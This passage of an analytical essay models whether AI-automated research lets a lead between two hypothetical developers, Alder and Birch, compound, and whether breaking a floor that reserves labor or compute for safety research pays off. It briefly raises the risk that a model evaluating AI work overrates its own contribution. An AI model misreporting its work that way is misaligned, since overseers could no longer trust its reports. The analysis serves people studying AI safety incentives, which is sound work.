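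No public measurement seems to show how fast leading developers copy each other's unpublished methods. Better agents might make copying easier by helping Birch work out what Alder has done. Alder could respond by keeping its best model internal, since rivals cannot distill a model they cannot query. But it would then give up that model's sales.

### When a lead pays for more chips

Sales can also increase a lead. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model so that more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data. They apply this to whole economies and to single firms, and say the effect on firms is "self-evidently already occurring".

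For two rivals, this breaks the assumption that both follow the same growth law. If customers move from Birch to Alder, Alder can afford more chips at the same level of A, and its calendar lead can grow even when x is zero or negative. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the extra revenue lets Alder increase its research effort by 5%. Alder then progresses about 2.5% faster than Birch, which adds about nine days to its lead over a year. The gain is small compared with the original one-month lead, but it would recur each year that Alder kept its larger budget.

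Investors could make the effect faster or slower. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies finance much of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. A developer that appears to be ahead might raise money for chips before its lead has produced any sales, while one that is actually ahead but keeps its best model secret might not. Even with the money, a developer has to obtain the chips and install them in data centers, which takes longer than giving agents new instructions. This feedback will therefore probably matter less during a breach of a few months than in the years after it.

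### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

A widening gap in algorithmic efficiency is valuable to Alder only if it leads to something Alder can use or sell. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could rapidly get better at optimizing training code while improving slowly at work where success is hard to measure or good training data is scarce.

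Suppose a 1% rise in A initially adds 0.5% to broad capability, but only 0.1% after 18 months. With x at 0.5, Alder's A grows from 1.10 to 1.83 times Birch's over that period. Its advantage in broad capability grows only from about 5% to 6%. By then Alder has much better research algorithms than Birch, but customers would hardly notice the difference between their products.

The distinction would matter less if narrow capabilities were valuable in themselves. A system that gets better at AI research may also get better at tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics, and a developer can sell programming help. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow system might discover methods that lead to broader progress, such as ways for a model to learn efficiently while in use. Alder's narrow lead could then become a broad one, if Birch had not caught up by then.

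Acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and show how it can happen when AI speeds up only one part of model training. Suppose training has two parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement reduces the total from 100 to 55, but even an unlimited improvement cannot reduce it below 50. AI can therefore at most double A, which can rise further only if someone improves the first part.

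A lead gained during such a spurt fades when the spurt ends. If Alder has made the second part ten times as efficient and Birch has made it five times as efficient, their total costs are 55 and 60, and Alder is 9% ahead. Later, Alder reaches 100 times and Birch reaches 50. Alder is still twice as efficient at the second part, but the total costs are now 50.5 and 51, so its overall lead is only 1%. Alder would have to use its lead before Birch reached the same limit.

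Early evidence suggests that agents run into limits of this kind. METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for a given amount of money. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance roughly leveled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Based on interviews with contributors, human labor cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The curve for agents comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. If the pattern is common, moving agents from safety to capabilities work would give Alder a quick burst of improvements, after which it would again depend on its people for further progress.

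## How strong the feedback is in 2026

Whether a lead compounds depends on the acceleration exponent, x. Nobody can yet measure x directly, so economists infer it from how fast algorithms improve, how fast research effort grows and how much AI helps researchers. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues that puts x below zero would put it above zero with a different published estimate of just one input.

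### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In their calibration, progress speeds up by itself if:

**return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1**

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, divided by the growth rate of research effort. A and research effort are both assumed to triple each year, so the return is 1. The last term is about 6.5, so models gain about 7 points when A triples. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

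The threshold is the point at which AI can replace growth in people and chips. If A triples in a year and each of the 7 points gained adds 15% to research effort, effort grows almost threefold, which is roughly what it takes to triple A again the next year.

To estimate the gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

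At 9%, the 7 points from tripling A raise research effort about 1.85-fold. The developer would have to add people and chips to provide the remaining factor of 1.6. If λ, the exponent for extra research effort, is 0.5, x is about −0.2.

### How firm the two numbers are

Published estimates of how fast A grows differ widely. The table shows the threshold each would imply if research effort still tripled every year.

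| Growth in A per year | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (used in the calibration) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All parts of model development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All parts of model development | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold, and x is about 0.04. Cunningham and colleagues list the tenfold estimate but base their calibration on the threefold one. They warn that outsiders know little about how much compute developers have used to train models since 2024, which makes recent growth in A hard to estimate.

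Other errors could raise the threshold. Developers now use far more research inference compute than they did when the threefold estimate came out. If research effort grew fivefold a year while A only tripled, the threshold would be 23%. The figure of 6.5 is also uncertain because it assumes better algorithms raise capability exactly as much as extra training compute does. Some evidence suggests that many algorithmic improvements work mainly in very large training runs, so the two effects could differ.

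The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain "very likely to be an overestimate", and it covers only staff productivity, which is one input to research. The survey also appeared with a third model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain and the 16 points don't describe quite the same change. However, the most recent points may each be worth more than 9%, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

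### Why code and time saved overstate research progress

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates how much more research they produced as a result. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

His simplest model assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI does not help with the other half, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Then:

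**researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83**

The estimate changes little if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers would respond to faster coding by spending more time on everything else, so they could produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding had become 23 times as productive. They would spend 17% of their time coding, and total output would rise 2.75-fold. If the two kinds of work are easy to substitute, researchers might spend 83% of their time coding, with each hour 4.8 times as productive as before, and total output would rise 2.91-fold.

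All of this assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If the true figure at Anthropic is 1.83, the eightfold increase in code is only a 4.4-fold increase in what the code does. If we also assume that AI speeds up writing important code less than writing unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2.

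Researchers also use agents to write programs that they would never have written by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. Suppose a researcher spends one hour getting an agent to build a tool that would have taken 20 hours to write by hand. If the tool is worth only 5% as much as ordinary code of the same length, it is worth one hour of ordinary coding, so the researcher has gained nothing, even though the agent appears to have saved 19 hours.

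Researchers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Developers in the METR experiment thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with AI, which would not apply at Anthropic. But METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in a February 2026 risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

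Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. The figure would be higher if AI also helped with other work. A 30% gain there raises the result of his simplest model from 2.83 to 3.22.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a correct figure for the uplift to researchers overstates the effect on AI progress, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that makes the pace of progress proportional to research labor raised to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, a 2.5-fold uplift makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The speedup falls to about 1.5 times with the exponent of 0.43 implied by Redwood's other guess, and to about 1.2 times with the 0.19 implied by Anthropic's estimate.

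This range fits Anthropic's April 2026 description of AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. METR later found a doubling in pace at Anthropic, but more chips could explain much of it. On Greenblatt's rule, tripling a developer's compute alone makes progress 1.6 times as fast. Extra staff and better AI would then have to account for a further factor of only about 1.2.

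The same adjustment lowers the gain per index point. The table spreads different estimates of researcher uplift over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its last column assumes that research effort scales with labor raised to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent. METR's survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, covered technical workers more broadly.

| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Gain per point for researchers | Gain per point for all research effort |
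|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 9% | 5% |
| Kwa, central estimate | 2.5 | 6% | 3% |
| METR's survey, upper figure | 2 | 4% | 2% |
| METR's survey, lower figure | 1.4 | 2% | 1% |

All of these are well below 15%, but the trend is upward. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In Kwa's simplest model, this means researcher uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.8 in half a year. If capability grew by about one index point a month, researcher uplift grew by 10% per point, which is equivalent to about 5% for all research effort. The same calculation gives an average of under 4% since February 2025.

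The recent figure would still have to nearly triple to reach the threshold. The figure could also be too high, since the amount of barely useful code may have grown along with the total. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025.

### What the developers' own measures show

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research it delegates to AI. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached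 AL5.

*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls this "the clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures how much work is delegated to AI, not how much faster researchers work, so the same index is compatible with different speedups. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work used to take people, and the 26% that AI leads now takes them no time. If the 64% at AL3 takes half as long as before and the other 10% has not changed, researchers work 2.4 times as fast. If the work at AL3 takes only a fifth less time, they work 1.6 times as fast.

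Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI work. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the index. If Anthropic used the same method throughout, a steep rise in the index is harder to dismiss than any single value.

The work that people still do can limit how fast research goes. The Next Web reports that code review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If review took 10% of researchers' time before AI and has not become faster, researchers can work at most 10 times as fast, however quickly agents write code. OpenAI's agents still need frequent human help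 with longer tasks, which suggests that supervision is a constraint there too.

Direct tests show that AI is strong at some parts of research. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview's decisions during AI research beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Models also generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Such tests may show which tasks AI can take over, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

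If AI were greatly speeding up progress, new models' capabilities should be rising faster than before. The evidence conflicts. IFP, a think tank in Washington, points out that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch AI has no stake in Anthropic's results and compares many developers' models, so its finding is better evidence about the industry, though weaker evidence about progress inside one company because it would miss gains in unreleased models.

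### Forecasts for full automation

The forecasts of very fast progress concern a later stage, when AI does all the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that AI will then make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means the combined gains from better software and more compute over one year at recent rates.

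Part of the forecast depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson start from estimates of r based on historical data. The estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and those for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. They put r for AI software at about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed.

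The later Forethought paper starts from the computer vision figure and makes five adjustments.

| Step | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
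| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is just above 1, and several of the adjustments are guesses. The first adjustment doubles r based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final value would be about 0.6, and progress would slow. The paper allows for this by giving r a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

At the paper's median values, x is 0.05, and each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the forecast speed comes from an initial jump. The paper assumes that full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It estimates that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. The evidence is mainly simple models and researchers' guesses, including those from a survey of five researchers.

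This jump could produce the 60% forecast almost by itself. The paper attributes half of recent AI progress to software and holds compute fixed, so three years of total progress requires six years of software progress. If software improved at a constant six times its recent pace, those six years of progress would take one year. The assumed range for the initial jump gives about a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold. The forecast is therefore only weak evidence that feedback will make leads compound.

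Making ten years of progress in one year is harder. Software would have to improve 20 times as fast as in recent years, on average, and have enough room left to do so. The paper assumes that software could advance by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of total progress before it reaches its limits, which it calls a "massive remaining uncertainty".

Other assumptions could make the forecasts too high or too low. They include no pauses for safety checks or legal review, and they assume that abundant labor can partly make up for scarce experiment compute. According to the paper, earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements, which would leave less for fully automated research to find. But developers would probably keep buying chips, which would make progress faster.

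### How much of the rising payoff is measured

Suppose Alder gains a one-month lead over Birch. In the original example, the lead is worth 10 and the net gain from the breach is 5. If AI already makes both developers progress 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast, the lead represents 1.2 to 1.7 months of ordinary progress. If the lead's value is proportional to the capability gap, it rises to between 12 and 17, and the net gain rises to between 7 and 12 if nothing else changes. The estimated speedup depends on measurements of code output and on models that convert them into research progress.

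Compounding currently adds little to a lead. With a gain of 3% per index point, x is about −0.4, and after a year a one-month lead equals 0.7 months of progress at the initial pace. If the gain is 9% per point and A grows tenfold a year, it equals 1.1 months. The available evidence therefore does not show that Alder would benefit much from waiting for its lead to grow.

A much larger payoff depends on extrapolation. If full automation made software progress eight times as fast, overall progress would be about four times as fast with compute fixed. That would make the lead worth 40 and the net gain 35. The measured speed-up accounts for 2 to 7 of the increase in net gain from 5 to 35, or at most about a quarter. The rest depends on AI taking over the remaining research tasks, and on the extra labor then speeding up progress as much as forecast in the Forethought paper.

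The first assumption has some support in current trends. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

Forecasters were more cautious about speed in a METR study from August 2025. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. These forecasts predate most of the rise in automation at Anthropic, so they may be too low. But IFP considers it possible that full automation would only keep capabilities growing at their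 current rate, in which case the payoff from a breach would stay close to its present level.

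## How limited experiment compute reduces and shifts the gain

The forecasts of a much larger payoff assume that extra AI labor keeps speeding up research even if the number of chips stays the same. The main objection is that the extra ideas would have to wait for chips, because researchers can seldom tell whether a new training method will help without testing it.

Suppose Alder's capabilities agents propose 1,000 ideas a week, but Alder has enough experiment compute to test only 100. If it breaks a 20% floor and moves its safety agents to capabilities work, it gets 1,250 ideas a week and still tests 100. The extra agents help somewhat, because Alder can choose the best 100 ideas from a longer list and plan each test more carefully. Once the tests are about as good as they can be, though, more agents add almost nothing. Progress may even slow as ideas get harder to find.

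### One formula for labor and experiment compute

Economists model such limits with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to AI research, it is:

**R = (w × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w) × N^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))**

Here R is research effort, C is experiment compute, N is research labor from people and agents, and w is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily labor and compute replace each other. For any σ, 25% more of both inputs gives 25% more research effort.

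If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute, and R rises without limit as N grows. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = C^w × N^(1 − w), and a 1% rise in labor adds the same percentage to research effort however much labor there already is. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of experiment compute limits how high R can go, even with unlimited labor. At σ = 0, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, so a surplus of either is useless.

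With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the formula simplifies to R = 2CN/(C + N). If experiment compute is fixed at 1, R is 1 when labor is 1 and 1.82 when labor is 10. R can't exceed 2 however much labor is added, so a tenfold increase in labor gives a developer most of the gain available from labor alone.

Breaking a 20% floor on one input gives capabilities work 25% more of that input. The table shows how much this adds to research effort in the same illustration. Two of the σ values, 0.83 and 2.58, come from the published debate.

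| σ | 25% more labor, when labor is 1 | 25% more labor, when labor is 10 | 25% more experiment compute, when labor is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| 0.83 | 11.7% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2.58 | 12.2% | 19.9% | 4.7% |

Unless σ is zero, its value hardly matters while labor and compute are in balance, but it matters a great deal once labor is plentiful. With σ at 0.5, a 1% rise in labor adds 0.5% to research effort when labor is 1, but only 0.09% when labor is 10. A rule such as Greenblatt's, in which progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55, would then hold only near the mix of labor and compute for which he chose it.

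### Which part of the floor is worth breaking

Suppose labor is 10, σ is 0.5 and progress is proportional to research effort. If Alder spends four months breaking a floor, it ends up about two days ahead of Birch if the floor is on labor alone, 27 days ahead if it is on experiment compute alone, and a month ahead if Alder breaks both.

In the original example, Alder gains 10 from a one-month lead and loses 5 from the missing safety work and added risk. Suppose the loss stays at 5. Taking the safety team's labor would give Alder a two-day lead worth about 0.7, leaving it about 4 worse off. Taking the team's chips would give it a 27-day lead worth about 9, leaving it about 4 better off. Alder would therefore honor the labor floor without any enforcement but would have a strong reason to break the floor on experiment compute. As labor becomes plentiful, the payoff shifts from reassigning agents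 to reassigning chips.

The same arithmetic applies to safety work that depends on experiments. If a safety team has ten units of labor for each unit of compute, losing half its labor reduces its research effort by only 8%, while losing half its chips reduces it by 48%. Honoring a floor on labor alone would require little sacrifice, partly because the floor would protect little of this research. Safety work that relies on theory or on careful reading of a model's outputs would depend less on chips.

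Labor and chips are also harder to separate when agents do the work, because a developer can often use the chips that run agents for experiments instead. Suppose all of Alder's labor comes from agents, and its capabilities agents use as many chips as its capabilities experiments. Shutting down the safety agents then frees enough chips to increase experiment compute by 25% and research effort by 22.2%. If its agents are efficient enough to need only a tenth as many chips as the experiments, shutting down the safety agents increases experiment compute by 2.5% and research effort by 2.3%. A floor on research inference compute is therefore worth breaking mainly when agents use a large share of the chips. The current share is unclear, because Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what developers spend on research inference.

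### How developers spend their research compute

Developers use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6% of this to the final training runs of released models. The other 90% or so went to trial runs at various scales, basic research, synthetic training data and unreleased models, so experiments alone took somewhat less. A 20% floor on this other compute would have reserved about $900 million for safety, nearly twice what OpenAI spent on final training runs.

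The pattern does not seem unique to OpenAI. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Without one family of models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

These figures are rough. The one for OpenAI relies on documents it shared with investors in September 2024, before the year had ended. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, so it counted $2 billion for research. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates the two categories. The percentages are also shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, so experiments' share of the actual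 computation is probably lower.

Spending can also give a rough idea of what each input is worth to a developer. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the developer adds 1% more of that input. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. On that estimate, 25% more experiment compute adds about 16% to research effort, while 25% more labor adds about 8%, so the safety team's chips are about twice as tempting to take as its labor. These figures hold only near the current mix of inputs, and they may understate the temptation to take chips, because a developer that cannot buy as many as it wants values an extra chip at more than its price.

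### Estimates from four developers

To estimate σ, economists can look at how developers changed their mix of labor and chips as relative prices changed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year. If developers minimize costs, the production function implies:

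**ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)**

When wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, a developer uses about 21% more research compute per employee if σ is 2, but only about 5% more if σ is 0.5. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and developers bought so much more of it per employee that Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58. On that estimate, labor and research compute are strong substitutes.

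The result changes completely if research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The alternative version of the model counts how many of these frontier-scale experiments a developer can run, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. As models grow, each experiment costs more, even though chips get cheaper. Developers may then have bought more compute per employee because they could not replace the increasingly expensive experiments with labor. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labor and frontier-scale experiments cannot replace each other at all.

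With labor at 10, a breach that takes the safety team's labor raises Alder's research effort by about 20% under the estimate that σ is 2.58, and not at all under the estimate that σ is 0. The value of σ also affects whether leads can compound. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and chips are fixed, feedback cannot keep accelerating progress unless ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different samples and a different way of calculating compute prices.

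| Sample or method | σ with all research compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 weakens the case for strong substitution. It is within the margin of error of 1, so it does not show that labor faces a ceiling. But a value of 0.89 would halve Alder's benefit from taking the safety team's labor, from about 20% to about 10%.

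The estimates for frontier-scale experiments are more consistent, but their data are weaker. Developers do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research spending was a third of its training spending in 2024 and applied that ratio to every developer in every year. The estimates of σ would be the same for any constant ratio, but if the true ratio varied over time, the estimates from both versions could be wrong. This is a bigger problem for the frontier-scale version, where a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. Epoch AI's breakdown adds to the doubt, since it puts OpenAI's other research compute in 2024 at about nine times the compute for final training runs.

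The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The model treats all labor as equal in quality, so it cannot show whether faster or more intelligent researchers would need fewer chips.

Taking training compute into account greatly changed the estimate. This favors the frontier-scale version, because the estimate should not have changed if total research compute were the right measure. But both versions could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, similarly argue that the debate relies on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize".

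### Why the limit may come late

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that chips will probably not limit an acceleration until a late stage. He first considers a low σ, for which the formula sets a maximum speed for software progress if chips stay fixed and labor becomes unlimited. The table gives this maximum for equal weights. Its last column applies the formula to Alder and shows how plentiful labor must become before breaking a 20% labor floor adds only about 2% to research effort.

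| σ | Maximum speed, compared with today | Labor per unit of experiment compute at which a labor breach adds about 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 100 |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 100,000 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 10 billion |

Estimates from other parts of the economy put σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. An estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit software progress to about six times its present speed. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a value like this would stop an acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold.

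Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and doubts one below 30-fold. He reasons that unlimited superhuman researchers could think of better ideas, test them on smaller models, stop unpromising tests early and optimize every part of the software. A washing machine factory has no equivalent to most of these options. He therefore expects σ to lie between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, labor would have to grow 100,000-fold relative to chips before it was worth as little to Alder as it is in the example with σ at 0.5. That example is severe because it assumes that even unlimited labor could only double the pace of research.

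This argument depends on his judgment and on conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a skeptic could accept that the maximum speed is low. His objection to the evidence from other industries is stronger. In studies of those industries, the ratio of labor to capital often varies only about twofold, while automation could multiply AI labor by several powers of ten. The first table shows why extrapolating that far is risky. Values of σ from 0.5 to 2.58 give almost the same gain when labor and compute are balanced but very different gains when labor is plentiful.

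Estimates of σ also tend to be higher in studies that cover longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganize production around whichever input has become abundant. Davidson suggests that fast agents could reorganize AI research in days or weeks. This speed matters for a breach of a few months, because if Alder needs half a year to find good uses for the extra agents, Birch will have responded before the agents contribute much.

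He also argues that more intelligent agents, as opposed to additional ones, might get much more out of the same chips. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. But a developer that breaks a floor only reassigns agents it already has, which doesn't make them more intelligent. This argument is therefore more relevant to the pace of automated research than to the gain from a breach.

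Davidson adds that some ways of improving AI, such as giving a model better tools or collecting better data from its use, need few large experiments. A developer could assign its extra agents to whichever of these uses the fewest chips. Breaking a labor floor would then stay worthwhile until the easy gains ran out, as they quickly did when METR's agents worked on NanoGPT.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software progress will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware, despite limited compute. He calls the numbers very tentative.

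### Whether small experiments are enough

Better algorithms could also relieve the shortage of chips. Eth and Davidson point out that past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If the same improvement also lets it run twice as many agents, the ratio of labor to experiments stays the same. Alder would then have as much reason as before to take the safety team's agents, even with twice as many of its own.

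The skeptic answers that experiments on models of a fixed capability become less useful as the best models improve. Researchers may need experiments near the frontier that each use, for example, 1% of the developer's compute, and better algorithms do not let the developer run more of those. Whitfill and Wu's alternative version works the same way, because better algorithms increase the effective size of training runs and experiments in the same proportion.

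Forethought's note offers two replies. The first is that developers may be able to learn what they need from smaller and smaller experiments. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size of the largest training runs, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this effect in their model but treat the benefit as constant. If agents became better than people at extrapolating, a developer could do more research with the same chips, and extra agents would be worth more to it.

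The other reply is historical. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If research depended on those experiments, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

Findings by Gundlach and colleagues weaken this historical argument. According to Tadepalli's summary of their 2025 work, they retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold, which leaves only about 2.6-fold for changes that help equally at any scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues also argue that pretraining efficiency has grown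 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, which compounds over five years to about 8-fold and 98-fold.

Measured progress may have continued even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, because larger training runs made existing ideas more valuable. This kind of progress would slow if training runs stopped growing, as they would if AI research accelerated while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

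The findings also suggest that small tests can mislead, because a method that helps mainly in large training runs may look no better than the old one in a small run. Alder would have to test it in a large run, or in a series of small runs of increasing size to see whether its advantage grows. If only large runs are reliable, Alder gains mostly by taking the safety team's chips. If the trend across small runs is reliable, extra agents can design and interpret many such tests, so taking the safety team's agents remains worthwhile. Gundlach and colleagues measured the scale at which innovations had their effect, not the size of the experiments in which researchers discovered them, so their work supports the skeptics but doesn't settle the question.

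### Newer models of labor and compute

Two models from October 2026 each cover one side of the trade-off. Tadepalli's includes AI labor but not experiment compute. Progress accelerates by itself in 49% of its simulations. Tadepalli presents this figure as a share of draws from plausible ranges, not as a probability.

Experiment compute could easily change this result. One of Tadepalli's two conditions is that the efficiency of AI labor grows faster than the inputs to research. The central estimates are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which give a ratio of 1.07, just above the required 1. Tadepalli also reports a growth rate of about 1.15 for research inputs that include experiment compute, but uses it only as the upper end of the range. If it replaced the central estimate of 0.86, the ratio would be 0.8 and the condition would fail.

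*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead makes the speed of research depend on research compute and on how capable AI already is. In one example, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, which is an elasticity of 0.5. In the paper's main scenario, a developer gives half of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. If this developer moved all its safety compute to capabilities research, it would have 10% more compute for that work. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would progress about 5% faster and gain about six days in a four-month breach. If a floor had reserved 20% of the same total research compute for safety, the developer would gain about two weeks from the breach.

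The scenario also assumes that AI able to outperform top experts makes research go ten times as fast as it did with an earlier system that automates coding, using the same compute. If labor and compute start in balance and have equal weights, the production function allows this speedup only if σ is at least about 0.77. The assumed speedup therefore implies a milder bottleneck than the example with σ at 0.5.

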